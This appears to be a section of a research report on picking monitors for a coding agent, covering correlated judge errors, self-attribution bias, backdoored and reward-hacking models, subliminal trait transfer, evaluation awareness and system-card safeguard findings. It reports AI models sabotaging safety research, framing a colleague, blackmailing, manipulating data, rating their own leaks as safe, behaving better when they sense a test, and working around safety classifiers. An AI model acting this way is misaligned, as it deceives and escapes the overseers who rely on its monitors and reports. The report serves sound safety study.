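Errors can overlap a good deal between developers without overlapping completely. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independence remains. Nine models from seven families decided, for 1,000 pairs of sentences, whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted the majority label as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A formula from survey statistics turns this into a number of independent judges:

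effective judges = judges / (1 + (judges − 1) × average correlation).

For nine judges, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, no panel, however large, could be equivalent to more than 2.6 independent judges. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent.

Many of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, so some of the errors may be defensible readings. But ambiguity affects people too, and Kohli's corresponding figure for human annotators was between 4.0 and 5.8 on three datasets, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. The models therefore seem to share some source of error besides ambiguity.

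*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), another study of model judges, reports a less extreme figure. Its ten judges with public weights were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Before seeing the results, the researchers predicted that errors would correlate more strongly within a model family or a prompt style than across them. Family mattered on one dataset, but even there the ten judges were worth only 3.4 independent ones. Changing the model family, the prompt style or the random seed used in training did not eliminate the shared errors.

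If two monitors each missed 10% of harmful commands and their misses had a correlation of 0.39, both would miss 4.5% of the commands (0.01 + 0.39 × 0.09). That is much more than the 1% expected if their misses were independent, but less than half of what either monitor would miss alone. Nobody has shown that a correlation measured on sentence pairs carries over to harmful commands, so the calculation only illustrates that a second monitor can be worth adding even if its misses are far from independent of the first's.

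If changing the base model doesn't bring independence, the company can look for other things to change. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, lists six things that two parts of a software process can share:

- training data
- the line of models they descend from
- the training procedure and vendor
- the surrounding tools and context
- the method of checking
- the standard they check against

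Switching vendors changes the third and part of the second, but usually leaves much of the training data in common, because vendors draw on the same public text and code. A conventional program that analyses code by fixed rules would check differently, and it would not share a language model's blind spots for the kinds of fault its rules cover. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) found that wrong payment approvals were associated with shared sources of evidence.

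The coding agent's monitor could look up which branches belong to the user instead of reading the agent's account of them. This might help more than a new base model if the agent's usual mistake is misidentifying branches, but it might not help at all if the usual mistake is misunderstanding commands.

### The same action in a fresh context

A monitor that runs on the same model as the agent can judge the agent's actions in the same conversation or in a separate one. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models judge an action more leniently when the conversation presents it as their own. The tests covered ten models and several kinds of task, including software fixes, insecure code and an email assistant that could leak confidential documents.

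The models rated actions in three formats. In a fresh context, the action appeared in the user's message at the start of a new conversation. In the previous-turn format, it appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model produced the action and the rating in a single reply.

For the software fixes, Khullar and colleagues could check the ratings against each project's own tests. They summarised the results with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen correct fix gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. When models rated their own fixes, the AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. This means they rated the incorrect fix higher in about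 1 out of 100 pairs in a fresh context, 8 in the previous-turn format and 11 in the same-turn format.

The bias raised ratings of incorrect fixes, where a monitor is most needed, more than ratings of correct ones. In some of the email scenarios, Claude Opus 4 rated a real leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak was its own action. Reversals in the other direction were 5 to 10 times rarer.

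Telling a model outright that it had written the code had little effect. When models rated the same insecure patch in a fresh context, average ratings typically stayed within half a point on a ten-point scale, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. Letting one model reason more did not consistently reduce the bias either.

The bias was also much weaker when a model rated another model's code. AUROC stayed at 0.99 even in the two formats that presented the code as the rater's own. The paper's text and figure caption name different models as the rater, so the direction of the contrast is more certain than its size. A company that tests its monitor on a fixed collection of bad code from other sources could therefore miss the problem. To detect it, the company would have to test the monitor on the agent's own commands, in the format that the product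 uses.

Khullar and colleagues recommend moving the review to a fresh context, which is an easy fix. Claude Code's auto mode and the reviewer in Codex already run as separate calls. A developer might ask for the rating in the same conversation because reusing the agent's context is cheaper.

A fresh context cannot correct an error in the model's weights, such as a false belief that a certain command only previews a deletion. The score of 0.99 suggests that such errors were rare among these software fixes. But that score is remarkably high for judging code by reading it, and Khullar and colleagues describe their datasets and prompts as simple. They did not study long sessions, in which the monitor may have to work from a summary of the agent's actions.

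To separate the two kinds of error, the company could test three monitors on the same commands from the agent: the agent's model in each of the two formats, and the outside model in a fresh context. The gap between the two formats would measure the effect of the conversation. The gap between the two models in a fresh context would reflect their weights, but also any difference in skill.

### Forty-eight versions of one program

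In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, students at two universities wrote 27 programs in the same language and from the same specification, without communicating. Each program had to decide from a set of radar points whether to launch an interceptor missile. The programs did not fail independently.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents instead of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, and each wrote one program from the original specification. As in 1986, a program had to pass 200 test cases to enter the main experiment, and 48 did. Ron and colleagues then ran all 48 on the same million random inputs.

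If the programs had failed independently, at least two would have failed together on about 115 inputs. They did so on 429, or 3.7 times as many. Using different agent systems did not prevent shared failures. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 87 of 158 pairs from different systems failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 34 of 52 pairs from the same system. These figures don't isolate the effect of sharing a model, because most of the agent systems ran models of several sizes or generations.

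The main cause was a mistake in geometry. Two of the program's 15 conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points lie nearly in a line, a much smaller circle can contain them. The Rust programs failed only on these two conditions, and at least two of them failed together on 419 inputs. The count was the same among the Python programs and among the Pascal programs, so this mistake probably accounts for nearly all of the 429. A reviewer trained by any company would approve the faulty code if it used the same formula.

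Letting three programs vote reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Ron and colleagues rightly take this as strong evidence that redundancy is useful even when failures are correlated, but much of the improvement came from two sound programs outvoting one very bad one. That program failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures, while the other 47 averaged about 173. When two of the three programs make the same geometrical mistake, they outvote the sound one, and the worst trios still failed on 419 inputs.

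Each configuration wrote only one program, so the experiment can't show how alike two programs from the same configuration would be. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write several programs for each of 224 competition problems. Voting among three programs from the same model produced 27% of the improvement that independence would have given, compared with 44% when the three came from at least two models. Varying the prompt made almost no difference, so rewording a same-model monitor's instructions may do little to diversify its errors.

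Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. The average overlap score rose from 2.0 on ordinary tests to 3.4 on edge cases. Part of that rise occurred because the score grows with the number of tests, and each problem had about twice as many edge-case tests as ordinary ones. After adjustment for this, the underlying correlation rose only from about 0.7 to 0.8.

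Nogueira and colleagues also found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, the opposite of the leaderboard trend. Differences between the tasks may explain this. When a strong model gets a multiple-choice question wrong, it has probably chosen the most plausible wrong option, as other strong models do. In programming, weaker models may fail on the same basic points, which stronger models get right. Monitoring commands is not obviously closer to one task than the other, so the company can't predict from these studies whether a stronger outside monitor would share more or fewer of its agent's mistakes.

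### A strong monitor or a different one

Making a monitor independent of the agent is worthwhile only if it reduces the number of harmful commands that get through. A strong monitor built on the agent's own model may catch more of these commands in total than a weak one built on a different model, even if its misses coincide with the agent's mistakes more often.

In Kohli's study, the best single judge was right on 71.8% of the first dataset and the panel of nine on 72.0%. On the other two datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Majority voting allowed several weaker judges with similar errors to overrule a better one. This comparison favors the single judge, since Kohli identified the best one from the same results. The best judge was a Qwen model on the first dataset and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second. The comparison also doesn't apply to a pair of monitors that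 can each block a command alone, because a weaker monitor cannot overrule a stronger one's decision to block.

In Nogueira and colleagues' study, trios of programs from a single model solved 92% of problems and mixed trios solved 90%, even though the mixed trios gained more from voting relative to what independence would allow. Programs had to pass a few basic tests before they could enter a trio, and strong models pass more often, so the single-model trios probably contained more programs from strong models. If so, the two-point difference reflects the quality of the programs rather than any advantage of using one model, and it is not the direct evidence for the strong monitor that it appears to be.

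A monitor can have advantages that the agent lacked even when both use the same weights. *VeriHarness* (2026), a paper on checking the results of long tasks, describes four. The checker may see several attempts at the task, and disagreements between them point to possible errors. It can focus on one claim at a time, look up a source or repeat a calculation to check it, and follow checklists based on earlier failures.

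Some models check themselves better than others, so the company would have to test its own model. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports that self-checking improved clearly with size within the Qwen family, but that a DeepSeek model about as large as the larger Qwen model was not a strong self-checker.

In published comparisons, "a different model" can mean several things. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) distinguishes checking by the same model, by another model in the same family, and by a model from another family. It counts Llama 3 models before and after fine-tuning as two families, so the models in some of its cross-family pairs share most of their training.

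Ghanem proposes a ratio that would help the company with its own test:

ratio = miss rate on the agent's own faults / miss rate on faults from an independent source.

A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher one means that the monitor is worse at catching this agent's faults than at catching faults in general. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two monitors gave these results:

| | Misses among independent harmful commands | Misses among the agent's own | Ratio |
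|---|---|---|---|
| Same-model monitor | 5% | 12% | 2.4 |
| Outside monitor | 15% | 18% | 1.2 |

The outside monitor's ratio of 1.2 suggests that the agent's harmful commands are slightly harder for any monitor to recognise. The same-model monitor's ratio is twice as high, so sharing a model probably makes it miss more of them. It is still the better choice, because it misses 12% of the agent's harmful commands, while the outside monitor misses 18%. It would miss more than the outside monitor only if its ratio rose above 3.6.

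The ratio helps explain a result, but the choice of monitor depends on the middle column. A company that picked the monitor with the lower ratio would let 50% more harmful commands reach its customers. The middle column can also be misleading if the tests never elicit a hidden disposition, as in the earlier example with the found password.

Collecting enough of the agent's own harmful commands may be the hardest part. An agent that takes ten harmful actions in 10,000 tasks would need about 200,000 tasks to produce 200. Khullar and colleagues avoided this problem in one of their coding experiments by planting bad instructions in the files and keeping only the cases in which the model followed them. The company could do the same, but it would then be measuring how well each monitor catches an agent misled by outsiders, and the ratio might differ for mistakes the agent makes unprompted.

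## Experiments with models that have a hidden disposition

The company cannot measure how well its monitors would catch a disposition it has never seen. Researchers can partly address this by giving a model a known disposition and checking which configurations bring it out.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave well until a cue appeared. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives an example of such a cue, the current year in the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions that come before the user's messages. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, the planted behaviour could survive fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which trainers provoke bad behaviour to remove it. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their cue better, so they only looked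 safe. A scaffold often writes part of the system prompt, so one scaffold could trigger the planted behaviour by inserting the date while another never triggers it.

Later work adapted this design. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) hides a model's capabilities behind a password and tests whether developers can bring them out without it. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* looks for planted behaviour in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. In all of these studies, the researchers chose both the behaviour and the cue. In more recent experiments, a disposition arises as a side effect of training, which is closer to the company's concern.

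### Aligned in chat, misaligned as an agent

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for outputs that score well. In reward hacking, the model scores well without doing the task, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied the consequences in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave models information about some reward hacks, through synthetic documents or the prompt, and then trained them on coding tasks where the hacks worked.

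The models learned to use the hacks. They also began to misbehave in unrelated tests, for example by cooperating with malicious users or sabotaging safety research. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad misbehaviour "emergent misalignment".

MacDiarmid and colleagues then applied ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests, in which the model carries out a task with tools.

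Suppose such a model misbehaved in 20% of both chat and agentic tests before the safety training, and in 0% of chat tests and 14% of agentic tests afterwards. Before the training, the disposition raised the risk of a chat product and a coding agent equally, so it cancelled from the difference between them. After the training, it raised only the agent's risk, so it no longer cancelled. A company that tested the model only in chat and applied the result to both products would estimate no difference in risk, when the actual difference was 14 percentage points.

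The UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the original effect with open models. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, found that reward hacking was easy to induce but that the misalignment that followed was inconsistent. These are the misalignment rates for the four runs in which a model from the Olmo 3 family learned about the hacks from synthetic documents alone:

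| Run | Open-ended chat questions | Questions about alignment | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15% | 15% |

In the last test, the model works as a trading assistant. It learns from emails that the firm will expand the AI trading programme if one more human manager turns out to have broken the rules, and it can invent a violation. The four runs differ by less than two percentage points on the open-ended chat questions, but range from 15% to 65% on this test. Models that score about 2.5% in chat can therefore pose very different risks as agents. Golechha and colleagues had not applied any later safety training, so safety training on chat prompts is not the only possible cause of such a gap.

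Reward hacking doesn't explain all of the 65%. A comparison model that went through the same training without exploitable tasks also drifted slightly towards misalignment, so the increase in that run is less certain. Two other open models, both from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family, never learned to hack from the documents.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer effect with Llama 3.3 70B. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found that telling a model during training that reward hacking is acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting, prevents most of the wider misalignment. Golechha and colleagues had seen no clear benefit from this method, but Jose and Stastny confirmed MacDiarmid's result. They then tried to instil the same idea before that training, using about 56,000 synthetic documents that present reward hacking as a useful way to find faults.

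The documents seemed to work. The model described reward hacking favourably, kept that view when challenged, and judged its own reward-hacking outputs more favourably. But after reinforcement learning it was more misaligned than models trained without the documents. Combined misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in the four runs with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 in the five runs without them (p = 0.008).

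In this experiment, one change to the weights made the model learn to cheat faster and judge cheating more leniently. Jose and Stastny did not use the model as a monitor, but if a company used it to monitor an agent built on the same model, the change would make both the agent and the monitor worse.

### Prompts and formats that bring a disposition out

Dubiński and colleagues studied how a disposition can stop showing up in standard tests but remain in the model. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of ordinary helpful answers and insecure code supplied without warning the user. Then they asked the models eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, once without a system prompt and once with one that asked for the answer in a template formatted as Python.

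| Model | Share of insecure code in training | Misaligned answers, no system prompt | Misaligned answers, coding template |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The template is harmless in itself, and many scaffolds specify a fixed output format. If a company compared two scaffolds for one of these models, one with such a template and one without, it would find a difference of 20 points or more that has little to do with the quality of either scaffold. The same two scaffolds might be equally safe with a model that was never trained on the insecure code.

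The cue can also be a topic. When a fifth of the training data consisted of poisonous fish recipes and the rest of harmless recipes without fish, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to general questions. But 8.7% of its answers to a remark about boredom on a fishing trip were misaligned, as were 4.3% of its answers to a question about making quick money in the maritime industry.

Further training on good examples helped, but less than it appeared to on the standard tests. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless answers. Misaligned answers almost vanished without the template, but with it they fell only to 0.41%, about ten times the rate without it. That risk is small for some purposes, but a coding agent that carries out thousands of tasks a day would still often produce misaligned answers.

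Inoculation prompts can themselves become cues for unwanted behavior. In one experiment, models trained with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character later took on an unwanted persona when the system prompt told them never to adopt one. Under one loosely similar prompt, some identically trained models never showed the persona and others showed it 90% of the time. The company therefore can't assume that a cautionary sentence in the scaffold makes its agent safer, or that a test result for one trained copy holds for another. Training on the model's own outputs and including its written reasoning both reduced these effects in some models but didn't eliminate them.

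The training data may look harmless. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on well-behaved examples raised misalignment in the subject those examples covered. One small Llama model gave misaligned answers to 31.2% of privacy questions after training on good answers about privacy. Because the misalignment stayed mostly within one subject, a general alignment test could easily miss it.

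### Traits that pass between copies of a model

The company also needs to know whether the monitor has the same disposition as the agent. A monitor that uses the agent's exact weights has any disposition those weights contain, but many developers would fine-tune a copy to act as the monitor, perhaps on transcripts or labels that the agent produced.

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues reported an unexpected risk in this kind of training. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They then filtered out everything except numbers and fine-tuned a student model on the sequences. The student named that animal as its favourite more often than before, although the animal appeared nowhere in its training data.

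The explanation they proposed depends on the student and the teacher starting from the same weights. In a simplified version, let *d* be the change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let *J* describe how small changes in the weights alter a model's outputs on the number prompts. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about *Jd*. Now let the student start from the original weights and take one small training step that reduces the squared gap between its outputs and the teacher's. Its weights change by

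s = η JᵀJd,

where η is the size of the step and Jᵀ is *J* with its rows and columns swapped. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

s · d = η |Jd|²,

which is never negative. Learning the teacher's numbers therefore moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, and the trait can come along with the numbers. If the student starts from different weights, its *J* is different too, and nothing guarantees a positive overlap.

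*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises evidence that the transfer of a trait depends on a few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would write different tokens. Masking those positions removes most of the transfer. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) suggests that student and teacher must share the internal structures that turn a bias into a slight shift in the numbers, so that the student can recover the same bias from the shift.

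In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much the teacher and student models must have in common for subliminal learning to occur. They trained small Pythia models on numbers generated by a teacher, under many settings, and counted the runs in which the student favoured the teacher's preferred animal more than every control student did.

| What teacher and student share | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
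|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights, but not the order of the original training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the training data, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Shared weights therefore make the transfer far stronger, though they are not necessary for it. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found a similar contrast for a skill rather than a preference. A student became better at counting letters by training on unrelated answers from a teacher built on the same base model. A student built on a different model, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

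Having different weights from the teacher protected the student from transfer much less when the student learned from the teacher's full set of probabilities for each next token. With that method, Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In 13 of the 30, the different teacher passed on more of the preference than a teacher built on the student's own model. In their smaller models, much of this transfer disappeared when they excluded animal names from the training signal.

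Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, because the effect vanished when they trained all the weights. But Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model. Nief and colleagues also found that the trait depended on the system prompt. In one setting, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in its training, but in 12.9% with an empty prompt.

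None of these studies trained a monitor, and a fondness for wolves is very different from leniency towards stolen passwords. Still, they give the company reasons to be careful about where a monitor's training data comes from. If the agent acquired its disposition late in training, a monitor fine-tuned from an earlier version of the same model might start without it but acquire it from labels that the agent wrote. Deleting the suspicious examples may not help, since *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) found that training on agent transcripts could induce misalignment even after a filter had removed the harmful actions. Testing the monitor only for the agent's exact disposition may not be enough either, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students sometimes acquire a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own.

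Labels from people, or from a model unrelated to both, would avoid most of this. The outside monitor needs the same care, because its only advantage in the earlier example with the 1/36 threshold was that it did not share the agent's disposition. The company should also test either monitor under the system prompt it will use in deployment.

### Tests that look like tests

A configuration can also affect behaviour by what it reveals to the agent. Suppose the company is choosing whether to tell the agent that a monitor reads its commands. The monitor is the same either way. A model without a hidden disposition attempts 10 harmful actions in 10,000 tasks, and a model with one attempts 50, unless the session looks monitored. (The numbers are invented.)

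| | Session looks monitored | Session does not look monitored |
|---|---|---|
| No disposition | 10 | 10 |
| Disposition | 10 | 50 |

Telling the agent prevents 40 harmful attempts if the disposition exists and none if it doesn't, so the difference between the two configurations depends entirely on a disposition nobody has detected. A test may not reveal it. If the company's trials look like trials to the model, the agent attempts 10 harmful actions in both configurations whether or not the disposition exists, and the company would conclude that the announcement makes no difference.

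Researchers call a model's recognition of a test *evaluation awareness*. In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported on models they had trained not to act covertly. The models often mentioned in their reasoning that the situation might be a test, and this reasoning made covert actions less frequent. Some of the measured improvement may therefore have come from the models' recognition of the test.

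Golechha and colleagues ran an experiment much like the one in the table above. They added different phrases to the system prompts of two versions of Olmo 32B, one that had learned to reward hack and one that had not. Phrases suggesting that the model was being tested lowered misalignment in the reward-hacking version more than instructions to behave well did. In the other version, the same phrases raised misalignment slightly, by up to 1.9 points. A hidden disposition would produce this pattern, but the researchers are not confident in the pattern because the effects and samples were small and they tested only two models.

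Ordinary models can respond to such phrases too. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values bias their answers, then repeated the experiment with a note at the start of every prompt describing the prompt as part of an evaluation. The note greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models. If the models had already been treating the original prompts as tests, the note should have changed little, so the original results are probably closer to their ordinary behaviour than the results with the note.

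Developers have started to report evaluation awareness when they release models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites documents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In 2026, an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned testing so often that the results would have been unreliable.

Counting such mentions is a poor way to rule out the problem. In each of six open models, Heidari and colleagues found a signal in the activations that separated benchmark questions from ordinary conversations, with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it had noticed a test, and the strength of the signal hardly predicted which answers contained such a sign. Part of the signal may reflect differences in style between benchmark questions and conversations,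 and the study did not measure whether the signal changes harmful behaviour. Still, given these results, the company has little reason to treat the absence of such mentions as evidence that its tests are realistic.

Making trials look more like real sessions and deliberately varying the cue, as Golechha and colleagues did, would both help with the comparison in the table. If a note about testing changes how often the agent misbehaves, the company's other trials may understate the risk.

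### Do planted dispositions resemble natural ones?

The usual objection to these experiments is that researchers created the problem they then found. A model trained on poisonous fish recipes may hide its disposition in ways that a naturally misaligned model would not, or it may be easier to detect. Golechha and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. Nobody can yet compare a deliberately misaligned model with the dangerous future model it is meant to represent, whereas biologists can compare mice with people.

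They therefore prefer models whose disposition arises in a way that could happen in practice. Reward hacking is a good candidate because developers do train models on tasks with imperfect scoring. However, MacDiarmid and colleagues had to supply knowledge of the hacks, and the weaker results with open models suggest that the outcome depends on details of the model and its training. The 70% figure comes from some tests of Anthropic's models and is not an estimate for the company's agent.

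Another reply is that one good example is enough to support some of the conclusions. If a company argues that its agent is safe because the model did well in chat, a single model that does well in chat and badly as an agent refutes that argument, regardless of how its disposition arose. The example doesn't show how common such models are.

Researchers have also found misbehaviour that nobody planted. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* reports that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of trials in some fictional scenarios. The technical account by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) adds that models across the industry sometimes took comparably serious actions. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on that evaluation. But Anthropic warns that training directly on situations like those in an evaluation can suppress bad behaviour there without suppressing it in other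 situations. MacDiarmid and colleagues saw this pattern with chat training. In a follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe four further kinds of failure in frontier models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and helping with fraud.

Misbehaviour that nobody planted can depend on context as sharply as planted misbehaviour. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) gave the same models two nearly identical tasks, in which they checked experimental data against statistical thresholds and wrote a report. The models misbehaved in 66.7% of runs when the report was for a journal submission, often by manipulating the data, but in only 4.5% when it was for a grant renewal. With only two scenarios, it's hard to say what caused the difference, but a company that had tested its agent only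 on the grant renewal would have badly underestimated how often it could misbehave on a similar task.

A planted disposition could still help the company choose between the two monitors. The company could train a copy of its agent to use passwords it finds, run both monitors on that copy's commands, and replace the guessed miss rates of 90% and 20% with measured ones. The same-model monitor would have to be built on the altered copy too, since otherwise it would lack the disposition. The company would still have to judge how likely the real agent is to have such a disposition.

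## What released systems and incidents show

Anthropic and OpenAI now release the same weights in more than one configuration and publish the tests they ran before release. Their reports cover real products without planted dispositions, but they aren't controlled comparisons. Each developer chooses which tests to run on which configuration, and infers some of its conclusions about one configuration from tests of another.

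### One set of weights under two names

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model as Claude Fable 5 for general use and as Claude Mythos 5 for a few vetted partners. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the pre-release tests, both have the same weights but different safeguards. Fable 5 has extra classifiers that react to requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, copying the model's abilities into another model, and developing frontier AI. Mythos 5 runs without the relevant classifiers.

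Fable 5 also contains a second base model, the older Claude Opus 4.8, which answers requests in Anthropic's apps when one of these classifiers flags them. In the developer API, the classifier blocks flagged requests by default. The name "Fable 5" therefore covers at least two configurations, which differ in how they handle the requests that worry Anthropic most.

| Question | What Anthropic tested | How the answer reaches Fable 5 |
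|---|---|---|
| How well can the model attack software? | Mythos 5 with safeguards off | By argument: Opus 4.8 takes over such requests |
| How much could it help with known biological weapons? | Mostly an earlier version without harmlessness safeguards | By argument: similar capabilities, then classifiers |
| How hard are the cyber safeguards to defeat? | Fable 5, and Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Partly by direct test |
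| How often does the model misbehave? | Mythos 5, with some investigations of Fable 5 | Mostly by argument from the shared weights |

The argument about attacking software is the easiest to check. In a test of writing exploits for known Firefox flaws, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Anthropic reports no such score for Fable 5 but argues that it would perform almost exactly like Opus 4.8, because the classifiers reacted consistently in all the company's cyber tests. On another benchmark, ExploitBench, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts.

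Let *e* be the share of attempts that get past the classifiers. Then, in the apps,

success rate of Fable 5 = (1 − e) × rate of Opus 4.8 + e × rate of Mythos 5.

With *e* at 3 in 410 and the Firefox figures, the result is about 9.4%, close to Opus 4.8's rate, as Anthropic says. With *e* at 10%, it is about 17%. These estimates are rough because they combine two benchmarks and assume that an attempt the classifiers miss succeeds as often as it would with no safeguards. The classifiers also took 27 turns on average to react on ExploitBench, so Opus 4.8 might get further by continuing the stronger model's work than it would alone.

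Uncertainty about the shared model's skill affects Mythos 5 in full but Fable 5 only through *e*, so it doesn't cancel out of the difference between them, much as in the earlier case of vetted access. The ranking is more certain than the size of the difference, because Fable 5 cannot be the more dangerous of the two for this kind of misuse as long as the shared model is at least as skilled as Opus 4.8.

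The size of *e* depends on who is trying. The UK AI Security Institute tested the launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards and got answers to single harmful questions within a few hours. About two days later, it could sometimes get several harmful steps in a row, but it could not reliably get a complete long task. In the Institute's separate capability tests, early versions of Mythos 5 had completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts. Multiplying these two results would not give a reliable estimate of Fable 5's risk, because a trick that gets past the classifiers may also make the model less capable.

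Some of the evidence on Fable 5's safeguards comes from a different base model, Opus 4.8. In a public competition, people made about 100,000 attempts to defeat similar safeguards on Opus 4.8, and two succeeded, each on a single task. In a private competition on Fable 5 itself, none of 2,000 submissions succeeded. Anthropic notes that the two sets of safeguards were not identical, because one component reads the model's internal activations and has to be trained separately for each model. Applying the public competition's results to Fable 5 therefore assumes that this component works about equally well on both models.

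Evidence about unprompted misbehaviour in one configuration can carry over to another built on the same model. In its launch announcement, Anthropic reasons that Fable 5's level of alignment will be similar to that of Mythos 5 because the underlying model is the same. That is sensible for a tendency that lies in the weights and shows in both products. But the system card's risk analysis treats Fable 5's behaviour as a mixture of two models' behaviour, and adds two risks that come with general access: that the model undermines research at other AI developers, or decisions in major governments. Anthropic considers both unlikely. It also says that it can't fully rule out a backdoor planted by outsiders through the training data, and that it sees little of how governments use its models. Both configurations would carry such a backdoor, but it would have more chances to appear in the one with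 more users.

A weakness in the weights can also be fixed in one configuration but not another. The new model did worse than its predecessors in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt of its claude.ai app. A developer who builds on the model with a different system prompt would presumably inherit the weakness without the fix.

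In September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, again with identical weights. The *System Card* (2026) for these versions describes Mythos 5.1 as having more permissive safeguards than Fable 5.1, but in testing it uses the same name for a configuration with no safeguards. Vetted life scientists get a product somewhere in between. Results labelled "Mythos 5.1" may therefore describe a less guarded system than any customer uses. The same model powers Claude Security, a code-scanning product open to all of Anthropic's enterprise customers.

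In the September card, Anthropic also raises its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", because incidents during cybersecurity tests made the company less certain. This revision is about the model that both configurations share, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

In fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, Mythos 5.1 also worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, or started helper agents with the checks switched off. This finding may matter more for a ranking, because a customer who relies on permission checks is much more exposed to this tendency than one who runs the agent in a sandbox with nothing valuable inside.

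### GPT-6 Astra with and without its restrictions

The general release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, but vetted defenders can get a more permissive version called Daybreak Blue. An even smaller group of testers gets the full cyber capabilities, as Axios reported in September 2026.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports findings about the model's weights, a safeguarded configuration, and behaviour in use. OpenAI tested the model's resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat its refusals, without the production safeguards, so those results describe the weights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested a safeguarded configuration, which refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones. To predict behaviour in use, OpenAI replayed coding tasks from its own staff. It warns that the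 results are more informative about internal use than about use by customers, whose tasks differ.

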